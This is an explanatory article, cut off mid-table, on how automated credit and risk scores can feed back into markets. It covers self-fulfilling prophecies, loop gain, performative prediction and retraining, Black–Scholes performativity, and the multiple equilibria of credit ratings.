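# Automated economic risk scores in markets: feedback loops, herding and self-fulfilling warnings

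## What an automated risk score is and how it reaches a market

An automated risk score is a model's estimate, given as a number, grade or alert, of how likely a loss, default, bank run or market crash is. Lenders use these scores to set interest rates, investors to decide what to hold, and regulators to decide which banks to examine. These decisions can change the risk that the model estimated. For example, a borrower with a bad score pays more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay.

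The standard illustration predates automated scoring and comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a flourishing bank in 1932, the Last National Bank, which held much of its resources in assets it could quickly turn into cash. One Wednesday, factory workers queue at the tellers' windows because they have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent. As the queues lengthen, more depositors come to withdraw their savings, and by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent. Merton contrasted the rumour, which affected the bank, with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit.

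Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a "false definition of the situation" that evokes behaviour which makes it come true. This definition fits risk scores poorly, because a 5% chance of default is neither true nor false of a single borrower. A wider definition suits scores better. A prediction is self-fulfilling if people's responses to it make the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if they make it less likely. For example, an alert about a bank is self-defeating when a supervisor responds by ordering the bank to raise capital and the bank survives. Merton called this kind a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. An alert can have both effects at once if depositors leave while shareholders put money in, and the outcome then depends on which effect is larger.

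Merton also reported that an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits, the average was 28. He argued that insurance had removed the reason to run, which reassuring words could not do. The comparison is rough, because Congress passed other banking laws in the same period and many weak banks had already closed.

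### Kinds of score

Scores differ in what goes into them, in the form of the result and in who reads it.

| Score | Inputs | Output | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit score | Repayment record, current debts, length of credit history | A number on a fixed scale, 300 to 850 for the common US FICO score | Banks, card issuers, landlords |
| Default probability of a firm | Accounts, share price and its volatility | A percentage over a set period, often one year | Banks, bond investors |
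| Credit rating of a firm or state | Accounts or public finances, analysts' judgement | A letter grade, from AAA down to D | Bond funds, insurers, regulators |
| Value-at-risk (VaR) and volatility estimates | Recent price movements of the assets held | A sum of money or a percentage | Trading desks, risk managers |
| Early-warning index | Credit growth, asset prices, foreign reserves, exchange rates | An index or alert for a banking or currency crisis | Central banks, investors |
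| Language-model reading of text | News, company filings, official reports | A sentiment score or a list of risks | Funds, central banks |

A score's inputs largely determine how soon the reaction to one score shows up in the next. Consumer scores are based on repayment records, which change over months. VaR and many default probabilities are based on market prices, so heavy selling in the morning can raise the estimate by the afternoon. Ratings are the least automated entry in the table, since a committee of analysts usually makes the final decision.

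The last row is the newest. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on text and that reasons and answers in words. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* of May 2026 included a study of how well such tools identify risks in official texts. Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks* reports that researchers compared dictionary-based word counts with newer neural-network models, some of them GPT-based, on every edition of the Review from 2004 to 2025. The AI models identified risks and vulnerabilities more precisely than the word counts did. This result concerns how well the models read text, and it leaves open whether the text scores would have forecast any crisis.

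Most scores in use come from simpler statistics. A report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for financial crises, reprints the results of a questionnaire that 85 EU banks answered in 2023 (ESRB, 2025). Most of the banks neither used AI for the listed tasks, which included credit scoring, nor planned to do so soon. Those that did use it mostly chose decision trees and regression. The advisers warn that the figures are dated. If a lender raises a borrower's interest rate because of a score, the borrower faces the same difficulty whether the score came from a simple regression or a neural network.

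### From score to action

A score affects a market only when somebody acts on it, usually by changing the price of credit, withdrawing funds, limiting positions or trading on the signal.

Lenders use the score to set the interest rate. A lender that expects to lose half the money on a defaulted loan needs about one extra percentage point of interest to cover a 2% chance of default, and about three to cover a 6% chance. It refuses the loan if the score falls below some cut-off. Bond investors similarly demand a higher yield from a company or government after a downgrade. The effect is usually slow, because a borrower with a fixed rate pays the new rate only on the next loan.

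Withdrawal is faster. Merton's depositors withdrew their money, and a money-market fund does the same when it declines to renew a short-term loan to a bank with a falling rating. Some contracts contain a trigger, a clause that forces an action when a score or price crosses a set level. One common trigger requires a firm to hand over more collateral after a downgrade, when cash is hardest for it to find. Whether withdrawals grow into a run depends on what each depositor expects the others to do.

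A risk score can reach a market through the position limits that financial firms set internally. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a position should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period, for instance 1% over one day. Banks commonly cap the VaR of each trading desk. When prices begin to swing more widely, the estimate rises even if the desk has bought nothing, and if it passes the cap, the desk has to sell. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) quotes a complaint from *The Economist* in October 2000 that many banks hold similar investments and run similar VaR models, so in a general decline they may all have to sell the same things at the same time. Regulators impose limits too. British life insurers had to show that they would stay solvent if the market fell a further 25%. The authorities suspended that test for several weeks after the attacks of 11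 September 2001, and in 2002 they weakened it to prevent forced sales of shares.

Investors can trade on a risk score without a rule or contract requiring them to. A hedge fund that sees a company's default score rise may sell its bonds or bet against its shares because it expects the price to drop. If the share price does drop, the lower price feeds into the VaR of everyone who holds the shares and into any default probability computed from share prices. One fund's voluntary sale can therefore push other holders over their risk limits.

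### Risk from outside and risk from within

Danielsson and Shin, two economists then at the London School of Economics, gave this the general name "endogenous risk". It comes from shocks that the financial system itself generates and amplifies as participants react to each other. They distinguished it from exogenous risk, which comes from shocks outside the system.

Danielsson and Shin illustrate this with the Millennium Bridge in London, which opened on 10 June 2000 and swayed so violently under the crowd that it had to close for more than 18 months. Each walker pushes sideways with a force of about 25 newtons at every step. When thousands of people walk at random, these pushes should cancel out, and the chance that everyone falls into step by accident is practically zero. But when a gust of wind moves the deck, all the walkers shift their stance at once to keep their balance. Their combined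 push moves the deck further, so they shift again, harder. Danielsson and Shin therefore argue that people on a crowded bridge in a breeze are almost certain to end up in step.

Danielsson and Shin argue that endogenous risk arises when individuals react to their environment and their actions also affect it. Poker meets both conditions, but roulette meets only the first, because no bet changes where the ball lands. When traders hold diverse opinions and positions, their reactions largely offset one another, and a risk manager does little harm by treating price movements like roulette. This approximation fails when many traders hold the same position, which is also when a firm most needs its risk model.

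They give the dollar's fall against the yen in October 1998 as an example. Hedge funds and banks had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy dollar assets, and a falling dollar put pressure on them to close those trades by selling dollars. In the week beginning 5 October, the dollar lost roughly 15% against the yen but less than 2% against the German mark. Bad news about the United States should have weakened the dollar against both currencies. Good news about Japan could also explain the difference, so the exchange rates alone do not show the cause. But long-term bond yields outside Japan jumped that same week, which fits better with investors selling assets they had bought with borrowed yen.

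The distinction affects what a model can learn from data. Danielsson and co-authors, in a 2022 passage quoted by the ESRB advisers, call AI well suited to exogenous risk because it can train on large samples and many repeated events. Crises are harder to learn from because they are rare and because people's reactions to the last crisis change the next one.

### Loop gain

How much the reactions add depends on one quantity, the loop gain, written g. It is the share of a change in risk that returns as a further change after one round of reactions. Suppose bad news raises a bank's chance of failure by an amount s. Scores rise, people react, and their reactions add gs. The scores then pick up the addition, and the reactions to that add g times gs, or g²s. The total T is

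T = s + gs + g²s + g³s + …

Everything after the first term is g times the whole series, so T = s + gT, and therefore

T = s / (1 − g), when g lies between 0 and 1.

With g = 0.5, a shock of one percentage point grows to two. With g = 0.9 it grows to ten, and with g = 0.95 to twenty, so when g is near 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the result. A higher gain also spreads the effect over more rounds. At g = 0.5 the first five terms make up over 95% of the total, while at g = 0.9 it takes 29 terms to pass 95%. Those 29 rounds leave more than two years to step in if each waits for a monthly credit review, but only about half a minute if each takes a second.

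The gain, g, is the product of three responses: how far the score moves when risk moves, how strongly users act when the score moves, and how much their action changes the risk. Suppose an invented bank's score rises by 0.8 points for each one-point rise in its risk. Depositors withdraw £5 million for each point on the score, and each £1 million withdrawn adds 0.1 points to the risk. Then g = 0.8 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.4, and a shock grows by two thirds. If any of the three responses is zero, so is g. The second and third responses are Danielsson and Shin's two conditions expressed as numbers.

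A negative g describes a self-defeating prediction. If each round of reactions reverses half of the preceding change, g is −0.5 and the total change is two thirds of the original shock. At g = 1 or above, the sum has no limit and the formula no longer applies. In a real market, such an episode ends when the sellers have nothing left to sell or when a buyer such as a central bank steps in. Danielsson and Shin observe that in a market with heavy borrowing, a moderate fall is unlikely, and the price tends either to hold or to drop a long way.

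Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010) describe the same idea as an equilibrium in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*. Actual risk depends on what people do, which depends on the risk they perceive, so risk settles at a fixed point, where perceived and actual risk are equal. If actual risk equals s plus g times perceived risk, the fixed point is again s / (1 − g). If the relation is curved, there may be several fixed points, which economists call multiple equilibria.

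In practice g does not stay constant. Tests on the Millennium Bridge found that the sway grew only slightly until 156 people were on the deck, and that ten more made it grow sharply. Two episodes in the market for gilts, British government bonds, suggest that the speed of selling matters as well as the amount. Hedge funds sold gilts heavily over a month in the spring of 2026, after conflict broke out in the Middle East. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concludes that their sales amplified some moves in yields but that the market went on working. In autumn 2022 pension funds and insurers sold only about half as much (80% as much by sensitivity to interest rates), but they did so within a single week, and the market seized up until the Bank intervened.

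### How far software already decides

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed firms about AI four times. They published the latest results, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on AI agents, systems that can act as well as advise. Of those 105 firms, 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

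Firms limit AI agents most where money is involved. At most 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or expected to within a year. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. The Bank of England reports that trading firms use the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding support and surveillance.

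The firms reported these figures themselves, and the figures understate how much happens without a person because the survey's questions on autonomy concerned AI agents. Decades before anyone spoke of AI agents, card issuers used software to reject every applicant below a cut-off, and traders used programs that followed fixed rules. A collateral clause also binds a firm whether or not it has any AI.

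Firms' dependence on outside suppliers has grown faster than the autonomy of their AI systems. DIGIT reports that outside providers supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024, and that three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms claimed to thoroughly understand the third-party systems they use.

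Regulators expect the 2% to rise. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and the danger shifting from harm within one firm to harm across the financial system. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined in November 2026 what happens when many agents respond to similar information. The Bank warned that such systems could amplify volatility and strains on cash. It is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, a simulated market in which central banks can watch LLM agents manage portfolios.

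## How a forecast changes the outcome it forecasts

In Merton's story, a false rumour about a bank came true because depositors believed it. The publisher of an honest risk score has a different problem, because a score that was right before publication may be wrong once people react to it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that correct economic forecasting was therefore impossible. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument that any forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. Adjusting the forecast for this reaction does not seem to help, because people then react to the adjusted forecast, and it has to be adjusted again. In *Reflexive Prediction*, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who disagreed with Morgenstern's conclusion, traced it to this infinite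 regress.

### Can a public forecast be right?

Two papers published in 1954 showed that a forecast can still be correct after everyone has seen it and reacted to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied forecasts of market prices. Herbert Simon studied election polls, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog.

Let p be the published forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let R(p) be the outcome that follows. A correct public forecast is a fixed point, a value where

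R(p) = p.

Such a value must exist if R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes very slightly. The difference R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because no outcome is below 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, because no outcome is above 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, where the forecast and the outcome agree. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a drawing exercise in which nobody can draw a line from the left side of a square to the right side without crossing the diagonal or lifting the pencil. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for several variables at once.

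The proof gives no method for finding the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster would have to know R, and therefore how far the public will believe the announcement. If people only partly believe it, R changes, and so does the correct forecast. He cites a 1964 model of a farm market in which the price reaches equilibrium only if the public forecasts are perfect.

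Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied an economy with many markets and uncertainty. He found that even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, there may be no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Retraining on the results

A lender can sometimes reach the fixed point without knowing R, by publishing a score, observing the defaults and updating the score. Suppose that 4% of an invented lender's customers default when no score is in use. Each percentage point on the score raises their interest rates enough to add half a point to the default rate:

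true default rate = 0.04 + 0.5p.

The lender does not know this formula. It fits its first score to old records and publishes 4%. Interest rates rise and 6% of borrowers default, so the lender retrains on the new records and publishes 6%. Now 7% default. The next scores are 7% and 7.5%, and each round halves the remaining distance to 8%, the score that produces an equal default rate. The coefficient 0.5 is the loop gain g, and s / (1 − g) gives the same result, 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08.

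At 8% the score is perfectly calibrated, which means that among borrowers with a given score, the share who default equals the score. Of 1,000 borrowers with this score, 80 default, but only 40 would have defaulted if nobody had used the score. Comparing scores with defaults cannot show that the score caused the other 40, because the comparison includes no unscored borrowers.

The result depends heavily on the coefficient. Every case in the table starts with a score of 4%. Calculated rates below 0% count as 0%, and rates above 100% count as 100%.

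| Coefficient of p | First five scores | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4%, 6%, 7%, 7.5%, 7.75% | Settles at 8% |
| −0.5 | 4%, 2%, 3%, 2.5%, 2.75% | Settles at about 2.67% |
| 1.2 | 4%, 8.8%, 14.6%, 21.5%, 29.8% | Reaches 100% at the tenth score |
| −1.5 | 4%, 0%, 4%, 0%, 4% | Never settles |

A negative coefficient makes the score self-defeating, for instance because the lender offers struggling borrowers easier terms. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical parallel in which a hospital predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted and arranges extra care, which keeps the patient at home. With a coefficient of −0.5, the scores overshoot in alternating directions before they settle.

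With a coefficient of 1.2, each rise in the score increases defaults by more than the score rose. The 1954 theorem still holds because the default rate, capped at 100%, is bounded and continuous, but the only correct forecast is that everyone defaults. In practice, the lender would stop lending before that happened.

In the last case, a correct score exists, but retraining never reaches it. A score of 1.6% would be exactly right, because 0.04 − 1.5 × 0.016 = 0.016. Instead, the lender publishes 4%, sees no defaults, publishes 0%, and defaults return to 4%.

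### The theory of performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended this reasoning from one number to a machine-learning model. Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, a list of all possible cases with their probabilities. The paper instead let the distribution depend on the model in use.

They write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Each record z contains a borrower's features, such as income, and the outcome, such as default. D(θ) is the distribution of records that results when people act on the model θ. Both parts of the record can change: a high interest rate can cause a default, and an applicant can close a credit line to look safer. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) gives the penalty for the model's error on the record z. The performative risk is the average penalty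 on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), for z drawn from D(θ).

Performative risk is a model's expected loss on the data that the model itself produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, and performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. The test for stability keeps those data fixed, even though using another model would change them. Retraining a stable model on its own data therefore brings no improvement, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber because the data it produces never contradict it.

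The main theorem in *Performative Prediction* concerns repeated retraining, in which each new model minimises the average loss on the data produced by the last one. The models converge to a single stable one if

ε < γ / β.

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data change in response to the model. If two models differ by a distance d, their data distributions differ by at most εd. Perdomo and colleagues measure the gap between distributions with the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. In the lending example, a one-point change in the score moves half a point of probability from "repays" to "defaults", so ε is 0.5.

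The other two symbols describe the loss function. γ is its minimum curvature, and the higher the curvature, the faster the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. For the squared error (y − p)², where y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, the slope with respect to p is 2(p − y). It changes by 2 for each unit change in p or y, so γ and β are both 2 and their ratio is 1. The condition therefore requires the coefficient in the lending example to lie between −1 and 1, which agrees with the table.

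The proof bounds how much a change in the model alters the next retrained model. Changing the model by d shifts the data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεd / γ. If εβ / γ is below 1, each retraining moves the model less than the one before, and after k rounds the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ / γ)^k times the original distance. In the lending example this factor is 0.5, so the gap shrinks from four points to two, then one, then half a point.

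Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the theorem needs each of its conditions. In one of their examples, the loss is linear, so it has no curvature, and retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how weakly the data react. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, also notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any condition fails. A particular system may still settle. The convergence condition remains standard, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) restates it as εβ / γ < 1.

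Real lenders also learn from limited samples. For that case, Perdomo and colleagues guarantee only that the model comes close to the stable one, provided ε is below half of γ / β. The lending example does not quite meet this stricter condition, though it would behave well in practice. With 10,000 loans in each round, chance would typically leave the score about 0.3 percentage points from 8%.

### A calibrated score need not be the best one

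In the lending example, the stable score of 8% is far from optimal. If q is the true default rate, the average squared error of a score p is q(1 − q) + (q − p)². Substituting q = 0.04 + 0.5p reduces this to

PR(p) = 0.04 + 0.42p.

The average squared error is smallest at p = 0. A published score of 0% would be four points too low, since 4% of borrowers would still default, but its average squared error would be 0.04, compared with 0.0736 for the perfectly calibrated score of 8%. The 0% score has a lower error because publishing it leads to fewer defaults, and rarer events are easier to predict.

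Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide such a gain into learning, which means fitting the present data better, and steering, which means changing the data so that it is easier to predict. Lowering the score from 8% to 0% slightly worsens the fit to the present data, raising the error from 0.0736 to 0.08. The fall in defaults then lowers the error by 0.04, so all of the improvement comes from steering.

A false alarm can also steer the outcome. With a coefficient of −0.5, publishing a score of 8% would reduce the default rate to zero, if the relationship stayed linear that far. The squared error would then be 0.0064, lower than the error of about 0.026 for the calibrated score of 2.67%.

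A lender can't use either result alone to decide what to publish. A lender that set interest rates from a score of 0% would lose money on the 4% who default anyway. If a lender repeatedly issued false alarms, customers would learn to ignore them. Squared error leaves out both effects. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data react weakly and the loss has enough curvature. In the original example, their bound allows a gap of 50 percentage points, but the actual gap is eight.

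*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) considers a forecaster that is rewarded for accuracy and takes into account the outcome its prediction will cause. The paper recommends holding the outcome fixed while choosing the best forecast for it, then repeating with the new outcome. This is retraining, and it leads to honest forecasts if it converges. If there are several fixed points (forecasts that match the outcomes they cause), the starting forecast determines which one the process reaches, so the forecaster does not select the outcome that suits it.

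### Option prices and the Black–Scholes formula

The best-known historical case is a formula for pricing options, which traders used to judge whether market prices were too high or too low. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset, such as a share, at a set price by a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published an equation for an option's value, to which the economist Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, also contributed. The main unknown in the equation is the share's volatility, the size of its price swings. Running the equation backwards from an option's market price gives the volatility that would justify that price, called the implied volatility. If the formula is right, all options on one share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility.

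MacKenzie (2003) reports in *An Equation and its Worlds* that Black and Scholes found only an approximate fit between their option-pricing model and prices in New York's small options market. When an organised exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices there initially fitted the model even worse. By the second half of the 1970s, the discrepancies had become too small to matter economically.

MacKenzie attributes part of the change to traders' use of the formula. Black sold printed sheets of theoretical prices. Traders used them to find options that were expensive relative to others on the same share, sold those, and bought the cheaper ones to limit their risk. The selling lowered the high prices and the buying raised the low ones, which moved both towards the prices on the sheets.

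The formula also assumed a market with no trading costs and unlimited borrowing at the riskless interest rate. These assumptions were very unrealistic in 1973 but became less so. Federal Reserve rules limited borrowing to buy shares, but an exemption let options dealers borrow the full cost of shares they held as a hedge, as long as the number of shares was close to the number calculated with the formula. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, conclude that the theory succeeded because traders used it and markets changed to fit its assumptions, not because it had discovered an existing pattern.

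The formula's share of the improvement is harder to establish. The new exchange made options easier to trade, and trading costs fell, which could also have moved prices closer to the formula's. Mixon (2009) argues that the formula refined valuation and hedging methods traders already used, and that some aspects of pricing did not change when trading boomed. He attributes the boom directly to exchanges and gives the new models a secondary role. MacKenzie himself gives several reasons for the improved fit, and there was no otherwise identical market without price sheets for comparison.

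*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) summarises a scale that MacKenzie later proposed for such claims. At the lowest level people use a model, at the next its use changes their behaviour, and at the highest, which he called "Barnesian", its use makes the world more like the model. The price sheets are good evidence that Chicago reached the first two levels. Whether it reached the third depends on how much of the improved fit came from trading on the formula.

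The close fit ended with the stock market crash of October 1987. Afterwards, options that protect against a large fall had persistently higher implied volatilities than other options on the same index, a pattern that traders call the volatility skew. The formula probably contributed to the crash through portfolio insurance, a strategy derived from it that required investors to sell more index futures as prices fell. The strategy was reasonable until many investors followed it, which made it dangerous.

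The crash also shows a simplification in the basic theory of performative prediction, which uses D(θ) and so assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. The Black–Scholes equation was the same in 1987 as in 1976, but many more people were trading on it, and in a new way.

### Performative market making

Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, express this kind of feedback as an equation for prices. A market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell an asset and earns the difference between the two prices. Let s be the asset's current market price, halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell, and let r be the valuation implied by the strategy that most market makers follow. The price then changes according to

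ds = ε(r − s) dt + σ dW.

The first term pulls the price towards the common valuation, and the second adds random movements of size σ. Here ε is the speed of the pull, not the sensitivity it denotes in the retraining theorem. If the price starts at 100, the common valuation stays at 102 and ε is 0.5 per hour, the expected price is about 100.79 after one hour and 101.73 after four. The price would approach 102 even if the shared model were wrong about what the asset is worth.

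The pull also makes the price look calmer over long periods. If ε = 0, the variance of the future price keeps growing with time. If ε is positive, then for a given path of r the variance never exceeds σ²/(2ε), and doubling ε halves this limit. A price can therefore look steady and agree with the common model because many traders use that model.

A trader who knows about the pull can predict part of the next price movement and profit from it. In simulations by Kleitsikas and colleagues, traders who allowed for the feedback earned more than those using a standard strategy, and their advantage grew with ε. If many traders switch to the better strategy, r changes and they have to redo the calculation. Kleitsikas and colleagues prove that this process has a stable state, in which the common strategy remains the best response to the prices it produces. They call the result of a single adjustment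 "performatively optimal", but in Perdomo and colleagues' terms it is one round of retraining.

The equation assumes the feedback it describes, and the tests are simulations, so the results do not show how strong the feedback is in any real market. Because ε is constant and positive, the price always moves towards the common valuation. The equation can therefore describe Chicago in the late 1970s but not October 1987, when trading based on the model helped to push prices away from what the model assumed.

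### When a small change causes a jump

Both the 1954 proof and the retraining theorem assume smooth reactions, but many real decisions follow a threshold. Suppose a supervisor orders a bank to raise capital whenever its published risk of failure reaches 5%, and the order cuts the true risk from 8% to 2%. If the forecaster publishes 8%, the supervisor acts and the risk falls to 2%. If the forecaster publishes 2%, the supervisor does nothing and the risk is 8%. In the drawing exercise, the curve jumps across the diagonal at 5% without touching it, so no published forecast is correct, and retraining alternates between 8% and 2% forever.

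The sensitivity condition fails here too. Scores of 4.9% and 5% differ by a tenth of a point, but the outcomes differ by six points, so ε must be at least 60. For scores of 4.99% and 5%, it must be at least 600. This minimum keeps growing as the lower score approaches 5%, so no finite ε is large enough, and with squared error ε would have to be below 1.

A jump in the opposite direction can create two correct scores, known as multiple equilibria. Suppose that lenders withdraw from a company when its score reaches 5%, which raises its default risk from 2% to 8%. A forecaster who starts at 4% and retrains on the outcomes settles at 2%, while one who starts at 6% settles at 8%. Both forecasts then match the actual default rate, so a small error in the first score can decide whether the company's risk is 2% or 8%.

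Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that randomizing forecasts can restore calibration even when reactions change abruptly. In the supervisor's case, the forecaster could publish 5% half the time and 4.99% the other half. The supervisor would then act half the time, and the average risk would be 5%, almost the same as the average forecast. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn such a rule from data for any pattern of reactions, as long as outcomes are bounded and the forecasts do not change people's recorded features.

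This kind of calibration is of limited use to someone who needs to know the risk of one bank, because each announcement is wrong by about three points and the errors cancel only on average. Perdomo gives an extreme example in which the outcome's probability is one point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. A forecaster who mixes forecasts of 50% and just above 50% passes every calibration test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike. But the forecaster's squared error is about 0.25, almost the largest possible in that setting, compared with 0.01 for always forecasting 0% or always forecasting 100%.

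The theory can hold for some jumps that are neither random nor smooth. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses retraining with no limit on how sharply a change in the model can shift the mix of people in the data, provided that it neither removes any type of person completely nor introduces a new one. That would cover a lender whose new score suddenly attracts far more young applicants, but not a company whose own default risk jumps when its score crosses a line.

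Individual thresholds also matter less when they differ. If a thousand small lenders each withdraw at a different score, the company's total credit falls gradually as its score worsens, and a smooth curve describes the decline well. But if they all use the same cut-off, as many bond investors do with credit ratings, the company can lose its funding all at once.

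## How a bad credit score can bring about default

In the extreme case, a company loses all its funding when its score crosses a threshold. More often, a bad score gradually makes its credit more expensive. For example, a hypothetical company owes 100, earns 8 a year before interest and pays 6% on its debt, which leaves it 2 a year. It has to refinance a quarter of the debt each year.

The company's score drops, and lenders charge 8% on the quarter of its debt that it refinances that year. Yearly interest rises from 6 to 6.5, which leaves the company 1.5. The lower profit appears in its accounts, so the score drops again. If lenders charge 10% on the second quarter of the debt and 12% on the third, interest reaches 7.5 in the second year and 9 in the third, which is more than the company earns. If the score had dropped only once, lenders would have charged 8% throughout, and after four years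 the company would have just broken even.

Default comes sooner when lenders withdraw credit. If they refuse to renew the first quarter of the debt, the company must repay 25 within the year but has only 2 in cash. It defaults even though it could have kept paying interest at the old rate. The default enters the lenders' records, and a model retrained on those records gives similar companies worse scores, as in the earlier retraining example.

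Any of these links can fail. Fixed interest rates delay the extra cost, and refusing loans can reduce defaults by stopping borrowers from taking on debt they could not have repaid.

### Two accurate ratings for one company

Suppose instead that the interest on the whole debt depends on the company's current rating. Either rating then proves correct. If a rating agency calls the company safe, it pays 6 a year, has 2 left over and survives. If the agency calls it risky, it pays 10 and is 2 short every year, and its owners let it default rather than make up the difference.

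In *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (2011, final version 2013), Manso worked out when a bad rating can bring about default. In his model, a company's cash flow varies randomly, and its owners choose the level, δ_B, at which they will default. The rating agency chooses its standards, H, the cash flow levels at which the rating changes. It cares only about accuracy, so it sets H to make each rating match the chance of default over a fixed period.

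Under stricter standards, a company gets a lower rating, and therefore pays higher interest, at any given cash flow. Its owners respond by giving up sooner, so δ_B rises with H. A company whose owners give up sooner is more likely to default within the period, so the accurate H rises with δ_B. In equilibrium, δ_B and H are best responses to each other.

Because each side's move pushes the other in the same direction, Manso could prove that there is always a most lenient equilibrium, which he calls "soft", and a strictest one, which he calls "tough". He finds the soft equilibrium by starting with the most lenient standards possible, calculating when the owners would default, setting accurate standards for that behaviour, and repeating the last two steps. Starting with the strictest standards leads to the tough equilibrium. If both searches reach the same equilibrium, it is the only one.

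Which rating is accurate for the invented company depends on its earnings. Above 10 a year, it survives with either rating, so only the safe rating is accurate. Below 6, it defaults with either, so only the risky rating is accurate. Between 6 and 10, either rating is accurate, because the company survives if it is rated safe and defaults if it is rated risky. A company rated safe can keep that rating as its earnings fall from 8 to 6.1, but if they slip further to 5.9, it defaults whatever its rating. Analysts call this a credit cliff. In Manso's model, small shocks can cause such drops, of several grades at once, even though the agency's ratings are accurate throughout.

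Manso also calculated how much the choice of equilibrium could cost. He assumed that cash flow tends to return to a long-run average of 1, and that interest after tax is 0.75 with a high rating and 1.3 with a low one. He also assumed that bankruptcy destroys a fifth of the company's assets. The model then has three equilibria, and the expected loss from bankruptcy ranges from close to zero in the soft one to about 10% of the value of the assets in the tough one. Manso found exactly one equilibrium under another common assumption, that cash flow changes by random percentages with no tendency to return to an average. Ratings still affect when the company defaults in that case, but only one rating policy is accurate.

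When several equilibria exist, an agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one. Manso proposes that the company pay the agency a small fee for as long as it stays solvent, which would give the agency a slight interest in the company's survival. Critics have long objected to fees from rated companies because such fees may buy better ratings. Manso accepts that risk but argues that it stays small if the agency has much more to lose from a damaged reputation. Manso also cites contrary evidence from mortgage securities, where He, Qian and Strahan found that a few large issuers received unduly favourable ratings.

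Competition between agencies can make matters worse. If a loan contract sets the interest rate by the lower of two ratings, one strict agency is enough to raise the rate. The company then defaults sooner, which makes the strict agency's rating accurate and the lenient agency's too high, so only the tough equilibrium survives. If the contract uses the higher rating, only the soft equilibrium survives. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts, in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

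The model leaves out a benefit of strict ratings because it assumes that a firm's owners cannot change how they run the business. Manso notes that if they could, the tough equilibrium might sometimes be the better one.

### Ratings as a way to coordinate investors

Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006), in *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms*, address the same problem of several possible outcomes but view ratings more favourably. They argue that a rating can give investors a focal point, an outcome that each expects the others to settle on. In their model, the company chooses between a safe project and a risky one, and its borrowing cost affects the choice.

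A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A company borrows 100 from investors who only need to break even on average. The safe project returns 130. The risky one has an 80% chance of returning 135 and otherwise returns nothing.

| What investors expect | Repayment they ask for | Owners' gain from the safe project | Owners' average gain from the risky project | Owners choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
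| Safe project | 100 | 30 | 28 | Safe |
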